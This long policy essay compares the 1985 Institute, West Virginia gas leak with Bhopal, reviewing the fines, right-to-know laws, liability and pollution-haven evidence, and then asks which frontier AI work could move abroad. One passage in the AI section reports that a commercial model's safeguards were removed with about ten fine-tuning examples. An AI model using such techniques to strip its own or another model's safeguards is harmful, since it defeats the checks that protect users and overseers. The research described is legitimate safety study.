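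When asked why the plant had not called at once, Epps compared over-notifying to crying wolf. False alarms can make people ignore later warnings, but in this case the control room was full of fumes and the plant needed ambulances. Five days after the leak, Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, reversed the policy and promised to "pull the cord first, then apologize if it wasn't necessary".

### What escaped and whom it hurt

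Counts of the injured differ slightly, which is unsurprising because five hospitals were involved. Coppock gives 134 people treated at hospitals and 28 admitted, six of them Union Carbide employees. The Los Angeles Times gave 135 treated and 31 admitted, and the National Research Council gives 136 and 29. OSHA later wrote that six employees and about 135 residents were in hospital. It probably counted the employees twice and treated everyone who saw a doctor as an admission. Hundreds more people got help for minor irritation at an emergency centre, and nobody died.

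The company's description of the chemicals changed more than the numbers did. On the first day it said the leak "never was a threat to the community", according to the Los Angeles Times, and the plant physician told hospitals that aldicarb oxime was a very minor irritant. Reporters then found that the company's own guidelines put the oxime in the most dangerous of four categories, along with MIC and phosgene. Union Carbide replied that the category was broad and that animal tests showed the oxime was about one-tenth as toxic as MIC.

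EPA officials said they had never seen those tests. The only studies in their files were from 1974 and looked at animals that had eaten the chemical, according to a second Los Angeles Times article under the same headline, *Carbide Halting Output of Pesticide in Gas Leak* (1985). In March the agency had fined Union Carbide $3.9 million for waiting four years to report evidence that another of its chemicals caused cancer in animals. The company did not say whether it had reported the most recent study of the oxime, from 1984.

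By late August the company had concluded that the cloud contained little intact oxime. It estimated the release at 650 pounds of methylene chloride and 2,800 pounds of the oxime's breakdown products. Coppock's total of about 3,800 pounds (1.7 tonnes) also includes 300 pounds of old residue from the pipes. These add up to 3,750 pounds, so very little of the oxime can have escaped unchanged. The National Research Council's figure of 4,000 pounds of "aldicarb oxime and methylene chloride" is a rounded total with a misleading description of the contents.

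So the week's argument over whether the oxime was as bad as MIC was largely about a chemical most people had not inhaled. Some of the suspicion was also unfair. One reporter accused the company of hiding the methylene chloride, which it had listed on the first day as dichloromethane, its other name. But a doctor treating patients that morning needed to know what was in the cloud, and the plant gave its reassurance before anyone there knew.

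### How close it came to Bhopal

The table compares the two releases. The Bhopal quantity is Union Carbide's own estimate.

| | Bhopal, 2–3 December 1984 | Institute, 11 August 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Material released | MIC and its reaction products | Breakdown products of aldicarb oxime, some solvent |
| Quantity | About 36 tonnes | About 1.7 tonnes |
| Duration | About two hours | About eight minutes |
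| Source of the heat | Water in the MIC, then MIC reacting with itself | Steam in the jacket, then the oxime decomposing |
| Temperature reading | Alarm disconnected, gauge ended at 25°C | Available on a computer, but nobody looked |
| Scrubber and flare | On standby and dismantled | In use, but part of the flow bypassed them |
| Hour | After midnight | Sunday morning |
| Wind | Light, towards crowded huts | Almost none, then light and variable |
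| Neighbours | Huts beside the plant, in a city of about 900,000 | A college next door, in a town of about 3,100 |

The operating failures at Bhopal and Institute were quite similar. Managers at Bhopal were preparing to close the MIC unit, and those at Institute were replacing their small aldicarb unit. In each case a reactive chemical sat for days or weeks in a vessel that the operators weren't watching closely. A runaway reaction then produced gas faster than the safety equipment could handle, and the public warning came late. Company doctors in both places played down the danger.

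Institute's equipment was in better condition than Bhopal's. The scrubber and flare treated part of the gas, the temperature instrument worked, and the plant alarm went off within a minute or two. Roadblocks and hospital care followed fairly quickly. The leak killed nobody, while Bhopal's killed thousands, because about twenty times less material escaped, it was far less poisonous, and people were awake and could close their windows. The better equipment and the emergency response don't explain the difference in deaths.

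Institute was too close to the plant for distance to give much protection. The college shared a boundary with the plant, though few people were on campus because it was a Sunday in August. A woman about a mile from the golf course smelled the gas when she went out for her newspaper.

LeRahn Guthrie, the fire chief who sounded the siren, had worked for Union Carbide for ten years. He told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that a strong concentration of MIC "would have killed everybody". He was exaggerating, but 1.7 tonnes of MIC drifting over a town that had no warning would probably have killed some people.

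Union Carbide could fairly reply that MIC would not have been in that vessel. The company had spent its $5 million on the MIC unit, whose tanks had refrigeration and temperature alarms, and the leak did not test Browning's account of how those tanks would behave. But it contradicted his broader claim that Institute was "an extremely well-run organization of skilled managers, supervisors and operators". In his account, if a contaminated tank grew hot, operators would pump it out before it could vent. In August, operators pumped out a vessel without knowing that they had left 500 gallons in it.

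### The fines

OSHA opened an investigation the day after the leak. According to its record of the case, *Inspection Detail*, it first proposed $32,100 in penalties and classified three violations as willful, meaning the employer knew of the breach or made no reasonable effort to remove a known hazard. In March 1986 it settled for $4,400 and lowered those three to serious. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that Union Carbide also agreed to buy a $25,000 simulator to train operators.

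The newspaper said that OSHA blamed the five remaining violations for the leak, but that is hard to believe, because the case record lists four of the five under the respirator rules. Better masks would have protected the men in the control room but could not have kept the steam out of the jacket. Only the fifth violation, under the general duty to provide a safe workplace, could have covered how the plant stored the oxime. OSHA had hardly any specific rules at the time about storing reactive chemicals in the wrong vessel.

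The much larger penalty came from the wall-to-wall inspection that began in September 1985. On 1 April 1986, OSHA cited Union Carbide for 221 alleged violations and proposed a fine of $1,377,700, the highest it had ever proposed. The labor secretary, William Brock, spoke of "complacency" and "a willful disregard for health and safety".

About 94% of the proposed fine was for bad paperwork, so the total is less alarming as evidence about leaks than it looks. According to OSHA's figures, published with Brock's statement, 130 willful instances at $10,000 each made up $1.3 million of the total. All but one concerned injury and illness records, and the exception was the practice of having workers sniff for phosgene. Missing injury reports do, however, make it harder for a company to see where its dangers are.

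The serious violations, which carried only $72,000 in fines, are better evidence about the plant. In the unit that handled acrolein, a toxic and flammable liquid, OSHA found a steam line connected to a nitrogen line that workers used to push acrolein between vessels. Steam that got in by accident could have started a runaway reaction. Two tanks of propylene oxide had no instruments to warn of a rapid rise in pressure. The Bhopal operators had lost about an hour because they lacked the same warning. The two tanks also vented untreated gas straight into the air. OSHA found all this in five of the plant's 18 units.

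Union Carbide contested the citations. In the July 1987 settlement agreement, it denied every alleged violation and paid $242,610 for Institute, less than a fifth of the original sum. OSHA withdrew many of the items. The $408,500 figure in news reports includes $165,890 for violations at the company's South Charleston plant. The phosgene violation remained classified as willful, according to *Union Carbide to Pay $408,500 Fine to Settle Health, Safety Violations* (1987), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

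These sums were too small to change how a company of Union Carbide's size calculated its risks. Because of Bhopal, it had spent twenty times as much on the MIC refit before any regulator fined Institute. The inspection probably did more than the fine, because it produced a list of faults with deadlines for correcting them.

### The laws that followed

In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which Tony links to both Bhopal and the Institute leak. It requires companies to report the hazardous chemicals they store, use and release, and local committees to plan for chemical emergencies. Companies in the Kanawha Valley had run their own emergency planning group since the 1950s, and an official committee for Kanawha and Putnam counties took over the task in 1987.

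One early result was a public exercise in 1994, at which the valley's plants presented their worst cases. Rhône-Poulenc, the French company that by then owned the Institute plant, presented estimates of a kind nobody had given residents in 1984: losing a full tank of MIC could endanger lives up to 9 miles away and cause serious or lasting harm up to 28 miles away.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, notes in *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) that the right-to-know law gives local committees no power to review a company's safety programme or take part in its hazard reviews. The board contrasts this with New Jersey, which passed a stronger law in 1986, and with Contra Costa County in California, which began auditing its refineries and chemical plants in 1999.

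Federal rules on how companies run dangerous processes took longer. Congress ordered them in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, and OSHA issued its process safety management standard in 1992. The standard requires companies that handle listed chemicals above set quantities to analyse what could go wrong, train their operators, review changes before making them and check a unit before starting it up. Such requirements are meant to prevent improvisation like putting aldicarb oxime in a disused reactor. In 1996 the EPA added a programme that covers the danger to people outside the plant.

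### Explosions in 1993 and 2008

Rhône-Poulenc bought Union Carbide's agricultural business, including most of the Institute site, in 1986. An ethylene oxide pipe exploded there in August 1988 without injuring anyone. In 1993 an explosion and fire in the unit that made methomyl, another insecticide, killed one worker and injured two. OSHA's investigators concluded that the company had tried to raise output without regard for safety. The president of the college next door complained that a tank with 30,000 pounds (nearly 14 tonnes) of MIC stood within 250 feet of the fire. Rhône-Poulenc then completed its $50 million safety project.

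Bayer took over the site in the early 2000s. On the night of 28 August 2008, its staff were restarting the methomyl unit after a long shutdown, with a new computer control system. The unit's residue treater was a vessel that broke down leftover methomyl in hot solvent. Operators were supposed to fill it with clean solvent and heat it before adding any waste, so that the methomyl would decompose as it entered instead of building up. They added the waste first, and equipment problems earlier in the process had left far more methomyl in the waste than usual. The methomyl decomposed in a runaway reaction, pressure rose faster than the vents could relieve it, and the vessel burst. The explosion killed two workers sent to find out why the pressure was rising.

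The Chemical Safety Board found that staff had bypassed safety devices meant to prevent this and had not tested the equipment properly before the restart. The operators also had too little training on the new computer. The process safety standard, in force for sixteen years, required a safety review before start-up, but Bayer's review was inadequate. In both this accident and the 1985 leak, a chemical that gives off heat as it breaks down became too concentrated in a vessel with too little solvent.

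A tank that could hold 6,700 gallons of MIC stood about 70 feet southwest of the residue treater. The 5,700-pound treater flew northeast. Debris hit a steel blanket around the MIC tank, and the blanket also shielded the tank from a fire that burned for more than four hours. The tank neither leaked nor overheated, partly because of the blanket and partly because the treater happened to fly away from it.

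The warning was poor again. Emergency officials could not get clear information from Bayer for about an hour, and the county's emergency director finally acted without it and told some 40,000 people to stay indoors. Bayer reported that the fire had consumed all the toxic chemicals, but it could not have known that because the MIC monitors in and near the unit were not working.

Bayer then tried to keep its records from the public by claiming that they contained sensitive information under a port security law. The head of its American company later admitted to Congress that one motive was to prevent a public debate about MIC. In early 1985, residents had learned of Union Carbide's internal warning only because a congressman released it. Almost 25 years later, they again needed Congress to get information about the plant, even though a right-to-know law was in place.

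### The end of MIC and what the record proves

Bayer did not rebuild the damaged unit. It cut its maximum stock of MIC by 80%, removed the above-ground tank and planned to restart a smaller operation. In January 2011 it announced that it would stop making MIC the following year, citing restructuring and an agreement with the EPA to phase out aldicarb. Residents sued in February to keep the unit shut until federal inspectors had finished inspecting it, and a judge issued a preliminary injunction. Bayer gave up the restart in March, saying it could no longer be ready for the 2011 growing season. No regulator had ever ordered the plant to stop making MIC.

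Institute still had serious accidents after MIC production ended. In April 2026, a hydrogen sulfide release at a plant owned by another company, Ames Goldsmith, killed two workers and injured about 30 people.

Institute's safety record is weaker evidence for the American standard than it seems. The plant made MIC for more than 40 years without a release like Bhopal's, but it would have had about one chance in twenty of doing so even if the chance of such a disaster had been one in fourteen every year. The record therefore rules out only a very high risk, which isn't enough to show that the risk was acceptable where an accident could kill thousands of people.

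The accidents that did happen are better evidence of the risk, and they suggest it was too high. Staff under three different owners mishandled reactive chemicals at Institute in 1985, 1993 and 2008. In 1993 and 2008, a large MIC tank was within range of the explosion. Good refrigeration inside the tank would have done little to protect it if a steel vessel thrown by the blast had hit it.

Even so, Institute was not as badly run as Bhopal was in December 1984. Its staff kept the MIC cold, and the same practice at Bhopal would probably have given workers there hours to act. But Union Carbide claimed more than this in March 1985, when it cited the American plant as proof that a disaster was inconceivable under its own management. A company can handle a dangerous chemical carefully and still run the equipment around it badly. The EPA reviewed only the MIC unit, so it did not examine that possibility.

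The people most at risk had some reason not to press Union Carbide harder. After the 1985 leak, Perry Bryant of the West Virginia Citizens Action Project told The Washington Post, in *Incident Sets Back Union Carbide Attempt to Improve Image* (1985), that residents feared the company would move to "the Sun Belt or the Third World" if they were too hard on it. In group interviews that summer, residents told researchers that the valley's economy would die without the chemical companies. Even so, residents and activists opposed weakening environmental rules to create jobs.

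## Whether weaker rules and lower liability draw dangerous work abroad

In August 1985 residents of the Kanawha Valley feared that Union Carbide would leave if they pressed it too hard. Whether they were right to worry depends on what the company stood to gain by going. A firm choosing where to put a dangerous plant can add up the same costs for each site:

total cost = production cost + safety cost + (chance of an accident × what the firm would pay for one)

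Weaker rules let the firm spend less on safety, and lower liability reduces what it would pay after an accident. Spending less on safety also makes an accident more likely. The payment is usually smaller than the harm, because some victims never manage to sue, courts tend to award less where incomes are low, and no firm can pay more than it owns.

The figures in this example are invented. They are in millions of dollars a year, except for the payment, which the firm makes only if the accident happens.

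| Choice | Production | Safety | Yearly chance of an accident | Payment | Expected payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, careful | 50 | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 59 |
| Home, careless | 50 | 1 | 1 in 200 | 4,000 | 20 | 71 |
| Abroad, careful | 52 | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 57.5 |
| Abroad, careless | 52 | 1 | 1 in 200 | 500 | 2.5 | 55.5 |

At home, cutting safety would save this firm $4 million a year but add $16 million to its expected payments, so it is careful. Abroad, the same cut saves $4 million and adds only $2 million. Low liability therefore makes the foreign site cheaper and also gives the firm a financial reason to cut safety once it is there. That reason applies even if the firm went abroad for another purpose, as Union Carbide did when it built in Bhopal mainly to reach the Indian market.

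In this example, forcing the firm to meet its home safety standard abroad would not bring it back, because careful production there would still cost $1.5 million less than at home. But the firm would stay at home if production abroad cost $56 million instead of $52 million, and shipping, unreliable electricity or a shortage of trained operators could easily add that $4 million.

### What Bhopal cost Union Carbide

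After the disaster, the Indian government wanted the case tried in the United States, and Union Carbide wanted it tried in India. According to Peterson, both took these positions because American courts made it easier for many victims to sue together and were likely to award higher damages.

By 1986 about 200,000 people were plaintiffs in 145 lawsuits in American federal courts. Union Carbide asked Judge Keenan to dismiss the lawsuits under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court turn away a case that a court elsewhere can hear more conveniently. He dismissed them that year, largely because most of the witnesses and documents were in India.

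Under the doctrine, judges mostly disregard the difference in damages. In 1981 the US Supreme Court told them to give little weight to less favourable law abroad unless it left the victims with "no remedy at all". The plaintiffs' expert, Marc Galanter, testified that India had about a tenth as many judges per person as the United States. He had found only 613 tort cases (claims for civil wrongs) in a major series of Indian law reports covering 1914 to 1965. Such evidence counted for little under the Supreme Court's test, and Keenan found two senior Indian lawyers more persuasive. An American company that builds a plant in a country with low damages therefore has a good chance of paying only those damages if people there are hurt, as long as the country has working courts.

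Groups supporting the plaintiffs warned that dismissal would create a double standard of liability for multinationals. Keenan acknowledged the danger but thought it wrong to impose American values on India's choices about risk. He also wrote that an Indian court might well order Union Carbide to pay a substantial sum, which would deter other companies just as effectively and "prevent a rush of multinationals to foreign locations".

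He dismissed the case on the conditions that Union Carbide accept the Indian courts' jurisdiction, pay any judgment that met minimal standards of due process, and disclose evidence under the generous American rules. In January 1987 an appeal court upheld the dismissal but struck out the last two conditions, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster at Bhopal, India* (1987). The judges reasoned that an Indian judgment would generally be enforceable under New York law anyway, and that it was unfair to bind only one side to American disclosure rules.

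India sued Union Carbide in Bhopal for about $3.3 billion. According to the Supreme Court of India's 2023 judgment in *Union of India & Ors. versus M/S. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors*, a district judge ordered the company to pay 3.5 billion rupees in interim compensation, the state's High Court cut this to 2.5 billion, and both sides appealed. In February 1989, "possibly with a little nudge" from the Supreme Court, they settled the whole case for $470 million, about a seventh of the claim.

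Union Carbide's $470 million settlement comes to about $820 for each of the 573,485 victims that Chemistry World reports as of October 2022. In 1989 the Los Angeles Times' *Bhopal a Hard Lesson in Value of Safety Rules* calculated more than $12,000 each, because it counted only deaths and serious injuries. The victims eventually received more rupees than the original sum would have bought, since the fund earned interest and the dollar rose. The government paid out over 30 billion rupees, or about 53,000 per victim, though roughly half of that came in a second round after 2004. The $820 figure matters more for judging what deters a company, because Union Carbide paid that much per recognised victim.

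The Los Angeles Times also estimated that damages in line with American incomes would have reached $38 billion. A company with $7 billion in annual revenue could never have paid that, so the figure doesn't show what Union Carbide saved by getting the case moved. A better comparison is the settlement of $350 million that the victims' American lawyers were negotiating, over the Indian government's opposition, while the case was in New York. With three years' interest at 8 to 10%, it would have grown to $440–470 million. By this measure the move to India saved the company nothing. But the lawyers were bargaining when Union Carbide had a strong chance of getting the case dismissed, and they might have got much more if Keenan had kept it.

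The settlement took 50 cents a share off Union Carbide's 1988 profit of $5.31, and the stock rose by $2 on the news. Investors had punished the company far more severely before any court did. Peterson writes that Standard & Poor's cut its credit rating to the lowest investment grade, and that institutional investors reduced their holdings from 65% of the shares to 35%. By December 1985 rival companies and speculators held about 30%, and Union Carbide spent years selling its more profitable divisions to fend off takeovers. The managers who decide where to build a plant have good reason to fear a takeover bid, even if it would enrich shareholders. The payment in the formula should include these losses, which Union Carbide suffered even though Indian damages were low.

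### Why the settlement stayed closed

In 2010 the Indian government filed a curative petition asking the Supreme Court to make Union Carbide pay more. Supreme Court Observer's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy Compensation* describes such a petition as a litigant's last recourse. The settlement was based on about 3,000 deaths and 50,000 minor injuries, but the government now counted 5,295 deaths and 527,894 minor injuries. By 2022 its claim, adjusted for interest or inflation, was between 122 and 140 billion rupees.

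The court refused in March 2023. The judges said a settlement could be set aside only if it was tainted by fraud, which the government had not alleged. They also blamed the government for failing to prepare for a shortfall. In 1991 the court had told it to cover any shortfall itself and to buy medical insurance for at least 100,000 people who might fall ill later, but it never bought the insurance. Five survivors' organisations condemned the ruling. One of their leaders, Rashida Bee, said the judges had deliberately ignored arguments that Union Carbide obtained the settlement by fraud, according to the Open University's *Bhopal 2023*.

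The judges were right to criticize the government, which had opposed the survivors' own attempts to reopen the case and had once told the court that the fund was more than sufficient. Union Carbide's lawyer also reasonably argued that the number of minor injuries grew partly because officials chose to compensate more people. But the settlement fixed the company's payment just over four years after the leak, when nobody knew the long-term effects of the gas. Indian taxpayers and the victims bore the cost of illnesses that appeared later.

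### How a subsidiary protects its parent

A company's shareholders are normally not responsible for its debts, even when the main shareholder is another company. Victims who sue a subsidiary can therefore collect only what the subsidiary owns. To collect from the parent, they must show that the parent was itself at fault or persuade a court to disregard the separation between the companies.

Union Carbide India's assets were worth only about 1 billion rupees, according to the Supreme Court of India. At the settlement's exchange rate that was about $63 million, or 2% of what India was claiming. To collect more, India would have had to enforce a judgment in American courts. Indian law made companies in hazardous industries absolutely liable, without the defences that American strict liability allows. Union Carbide could have argued there that a judgment on that basis denied it due process.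 The judges gave this risk as one reason for accepting the settlement.

The separation also helped Union Carbide argue that it was not at fault. Under its policy manual, staff were to deal with affiliates at "arm's length" and charge them what an unrelated company would pay for the same technology. In the New York case, the company's witnesses applied this to the training at Institute, saying that the Indian company had chosen the trainees and paid for the course. This defence is stronger when a parent does less at its subsidiary's plant.

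Liability can give a parent company a bad incentive to know less about its foreign plants. When Union Carbide sent a team to inspect the Bhopal plant in 1982, it created a written record that the plaintiffs could use to show what the parent knew. A company that never inspects its subsidiary leaves no such record. There is no evidence that Union Carbide stopped sending teams for this reason.

Operating through a subsidiary at Bhopal gave Union Carbide far from complete protection. The parent paid more than seven times what the subsidiary owned, and it suffered most of the damage in the financial markets. A firm that wants more distance from liability can buy from a supplier in which it owns no shares.

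### Evidence that strict rules move dirty industries

Economists studying whether weaker rules draw dangerous work abroad have mostly looked at pollution rather than accidents. The pollution haven hypothesis is that strict rules at home push dirty or dangerous production to places with weaker rules.

Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, studied US trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. They compared the change in each industry's pollution-control costs with the change in its net imports (imports minus exports). Net imports rose most in the industries whose costs had risen most. For the average industry, they attribute to regulation an increase in net imports equal to 10% of the total growth in trade. In an earlier version of the paper, they put the share at more than half for the 20 industries that regulation hit hardest.

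This is good evidence that regulation affects trade, but weaker evidence that factories move. For example, imports can rise because an existing Canadian competitor expands. *Pollution Havens* (2022), a paper from Oxford University's Smith School, points out that studies of American trade flows do not consider how and where foreign production or pollution changes. It cites as an exception Eskeland and Harrison (2003), who found little evidence of an effect.

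*North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2022) describes the clearest case of relocation. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit for lead in the air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico kept its limit at 1.5. Most of the American plants that had to change recycled lead from used car batteries and similar products. Lead levels near the affected plants fell by 44% relative to levels near plants that already met the new limit.

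Exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly flat from 2005 to 2008, then quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014. A statistical test dates the break in the trend to between May and August 2009. Value added at Mexican recycling plants (the value of their output minus what they spent on materials and services) grew by 62% from 2003 to 2008 and by 243% over the next five years. In similar Mexican industries, it grew by 78% in the first period and fell by 2% in the second.

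To measure the effect on health, Tanaka and colleagues compared babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with those whose mothers lived two to four miles away. Before the change, 12.8% of the babies in the nearer group born in Ministry of Health hospitals, which mainly treat poorer patients, weighed less than 2.5 kilograms at birth. That share rose by 4.8 percentage points relative to births farther away, and average birth weight fell by 38.5 grams. The economists found no significant effect in private or other public hospitals.

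The timing makes it hard to explain the trade figures without the American rule. The health estimate is less certain. Mexico did not systematically measure lead in the air outside its capital, so nobody can check how much exposure increased. The estimated effect is also much larger than most studies of industrial pollution have found. A study of plant openings in the United States found that the rate of low birth weight rose by 0.2 percentage points among mothers living within a mile. Battery recycling emits an unusual amount of lead, which could explain some of the gap.

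Even here, most of the industry stayed in the United States. American output of lead from used batteries fell by 13% between 2007 and 2014, and 10 of the original 15 plants were still running in 2014. The equipment to meet the new limit would have cost 14 plants a total of about $9.6 million a year, or an average of less than $700,000 each. That was enough to move some of the work abroad, but after the limit came in, Johnson Controls opened the first new American recycling plant in 20 years.

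The Basel Convention also restricted where the batteries could go. It generally bars its members from trading hazardous waste with countries that have not ratified it, such as the United States, which had separate agreements covering such exports only with Canada and Mexico. Without the convention, some of the batteries might have gone to countries with even weaker rules.

### Why older studies found so little

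Around the time of the Bhopal disaster and long afterwards, many economists found that regulation had only small effects on trade. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) explain why an average can hide a larger effect. Most trade takes place between rich countries, whose rules are fairly similar. Pollution control is also a small part of total costs in most industries, so even a large difference in rules barely changes where it is cheapest to produce.

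The industries with the highest pollution-control costs tend to be the hardest to move. A steelworks or refinery needs heavy equipment, good transport and nearby suppliers, and its owner may put up with expensive rules rather than abandon it. Ederington and colleagues found a significant effect when they looked separately at imports from developing countries and at polluting industries that could move easily. Battery recycling has high control costs but is easier to move, because trucks can carry the used batteries and the recovered lead.

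Levinson and Taylor add statistical reasons why data can understate the effect of strict rules. A country may have cheap energy or rich ores that attract dirty industries despite strict rules, so the rules don't appear to drive industry away. Governments may also set their rules partly in response to trade. And when an industry's dirtiest producers leave, its average pollution-control cost can fall just when regulation is having the most effect.

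Some evidence points the other way. Tanaka and colleagues cite Hanna (2010), who found that American clean-air rules increased companies' investment abroad, but not disproportionately in developing countries. They also quote the World Bank, which wrote in 2020 that strict rules had not led to large relocations. The bank could be right about the overall volume of production while missing serious harm in a small industry. Castleman reaches a similar view from case histories, counting relatively few true "runaway" industries, among them asbestos textiles, benzidine dyes and the recovery of arsenic from copper smelting. One American asbestos company, Amatex, moved production just across the Mexican border.

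These findings apply only partly to accidents like the one at Bhopal. A firm that escapes a rule requiring pollution filters saves money every year. A disaster, by contrast, carries a small chance of an enormous bill, which managers may underestimate or leave to their successors. Low liability abroad might therefore attract fewer firms than the formula predicts. Liability at home would also do little to make such managers careful, because they would ignore the risk there too.

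### One standard worldwide

After Bhopal, some companies seem to have decided that weakly regulated countries were too risky. Thomas Gladwin, a professor at New York University's business school, told the Los Angeles Times in 1989 that there had been relatively less investment in plants in developing countries. He said more companies were choosing to put hazardous plants where there were inspections and educated workers. The newspaper gave no figures to support this, but the choice is consistent with the formula. If a company expects to pay heavily wherever an accident happens, a country with good inspectors and trained operators can be the cheaper site because an accident there is less likely.

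Castleman writes that major chemical companies also responded by issuing global policies in the late 1980s, which said in various ways that they had no double standards. Multinationals had made such claims before, and he says that conditions at their subsidiaries in Asia, Latin America and Africa frequently contradicted them. In 1984 the International Labour Office also found that multinationals' operations in their home countries were generally safer than their subsidiaries in developing countries.

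Castleman thinks the later pledges had some value, because a government could ask a company to show that a proposed plant met the highest standard it used anywhere. But he argues that companies now avoid the issue by working through suppliers, contractors and licensees, which they often don't name. He has testified for decades in lawsuits by asbestos victims, so he is not neutral about corporate promises, and he does not count how many companies kept theirs. He reports that Unilever and the chemical company ICI announced they would not use asbestos in new buildings anywhere, but that their officials were reluctant to release the text of those policies.

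A company's safety promises are easier to trust when outsiders can check them. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,138 garment workers who made clothes for well-known foreign brands. More than 150 brands and retailers then signed a legally binding agreement that provided for independent inspections of 1,800 factories. The inspectors published their findings, with photographs, and the companies had to pay their suppliers enough to cover repairs. Walmart and Gap declined to sign and set up voluntary programmes instead.

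Even a multinational that keeps its promise may not reduce the danger. The large international asbestos companies had all left the industry by the early 2000s, and local firms took over much of the business. World consumption has since stayed at about 2 million tons a year, as some countries banned asbestos and others used more.

### The threat to leave

A company can gain from weaker rules abroad without moving, if officials at home believe that it might move. In an example Castleman gives, companies threatened to leave New York for other states when it was introducing a workers' compensation law in 1935, and they won weaker terms. For decades afterwards, he writes, states avoided putting up "barriers to industry". Some published limits for toxic substances in workplace air but did not enforce them.

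The groups supporting the Bhopal plaintiffs made the same argument to Keenan. They said that if American companies faced lower liability abroad, hazardous industries could demand weaker health and environmental standards in return for staying in the United States. Keenan replied that American legislators would surely not relax their standards because other countries had lower ones, and that convenience and taxes also influence where companies build.

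He was right about Congress in the short run, since it passed the right-to-know law a few months later. But his answer overlooked that such threats usually work without legislators repealing anything, because an inspector can be lenient or residents can decide not to complain. The fear that the activist Perry Bryant described to The Washington Post after the Institute leak could lead to either, even if Union Carbide never threatened to leave.

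Companies that oppose a new rule, including some AI developers, have an incentive to say they will leave even if they don't mean it, and outsiders seldom see the figures that would show whether they would. But outsiders can at least ask how easily the work could move. In August 1985 Union Carbide had just moved its aldicarb production from Georgia to Institute and spent $5 million on the MIC unit there. The plant's later owners kept making MIC there for more than twenty years, even as federal rules tightened.

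## Which frontier AI work could be moved to another country

A chemical plant's equipment, its operators and most of the people it endangers are in one place. To make MIC in Bhopal, Union Carbide had to build a unit there and train people to run it. A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, can have its researchers in San Francisco, its chips in Texas and its users in India, and it can move one of these without the others. It could therefore move some of its risky work abroad in a day, but other work would take years to move.

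An MIC leak poisons people near the plant, so a company that builds the plant abroad puts foreigners at risk instead of its neighbours. But a model that can write code and use the internet can damage computers in any country, wherever its chips are. Moving such a model abroad would do little to protect people at home, who could still sue the developer or press for new laws.

### Where the chips are

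Developers train and run their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), most of which are in two countries. According to 2025 data from the research group Epoch AI, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's GPU clusters, China had about 15%, and all other countries combined had roughly a tenth.

In 2024 Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted cloud regions, the places where cloud companies rent out computing, and found regions with GPUs in 30 countries. China and the United States had 49 of them, and the rest of the world had 52. This count looks quite different from the earlier figures because a region counts once however few chips it has. Many countries can run a finished model, but very few could train a new one at the frontier. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call the countries with chips suited to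 training the "Compute North" and those with chips suited only to running models the "Compute South".

These figures are one to two years old, and American developers' sites abroad, such as those in the Gulf and India, may have changed them. But the American share would have to fall a lot before a large developer could find enough chips elsewhere at short notice.

The United States also restricts exports of the most advanced chips. For many destinations, a developer trying to escape American rules would first need an American licence to export its chips. Smuggling is a poor alternative. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice broke it up. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, a small fraction of what the largest training clusters use. A company with investors and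 business customers could also hardly train its main product on smuggled chips.

Gomes argues that export controls cannot stop capable models from appearing, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that it claimed could rival the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. This suggests that a developer willing to stay slightly behind the frontier needs fewer chips. The example is less relevant to companies that might leave the United States, because they are competing to be first and would lose much of their advantage by moving somewhere with less computing power.

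### How quickly each kind of work could move

The times in this table are rough estimates for a company that already has a model and plenty of money.

| Work | What it needs | What keeps it in place | Time to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | A very large cluster and the power to run it | Chips, electricity, export licences, fear of theft | Months at an existing site, years at a new one |
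| Reinforcement learning with tools | Many chips, but not all in one place | Chips, fear of theft | Weeks to months |
| Internal deployment | Chips and the company's own staff | The staff | Days for the chips, years for the staff |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Few chips and some specialists | Secrecy and trust | Days to weeks |
| Early release to users | A network connection | Reputation and local law | Hours to days |

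Large training runs are the hardest to move. Most of the computing goes into pre-training, when a model learns its basic abilities from a huge dataset. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. According to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026), Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated clusters to make theft harder, and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security vulnerabilities. It would have to repeat much of that work at a foreign site, where the host government might want the model for itself.

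Copying a trained model to another country is technically easy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer in about 27 minutes. The developer can then continue training it there.

Reinforcement learning is one kind of training that developers could continue in another country. The model attempts many tasks, and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The model often uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, so it acts on other computer systems as well as producing text. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which the developer can spread across several smaller sites. A country that couldn't host a pre-training run might therefore still host this stage.

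Some changes to a model take almost no computing. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues removed a commercial model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. The UK AI Security Institute similarly found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough. Training a frontier model takes far more computing, but a shortage of chips abroad won't keep every dangerous modification in the United States.

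Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company. The model can run on chips anywhere, but its users are the company's researchers and engineers, many of whom would refuse to emigrate. The company also has little reason to ask them to, because outsiders seldom see how it uses a model internally. Internal deployment at home therefore already gets less scrutiny than a public release would get abroad.

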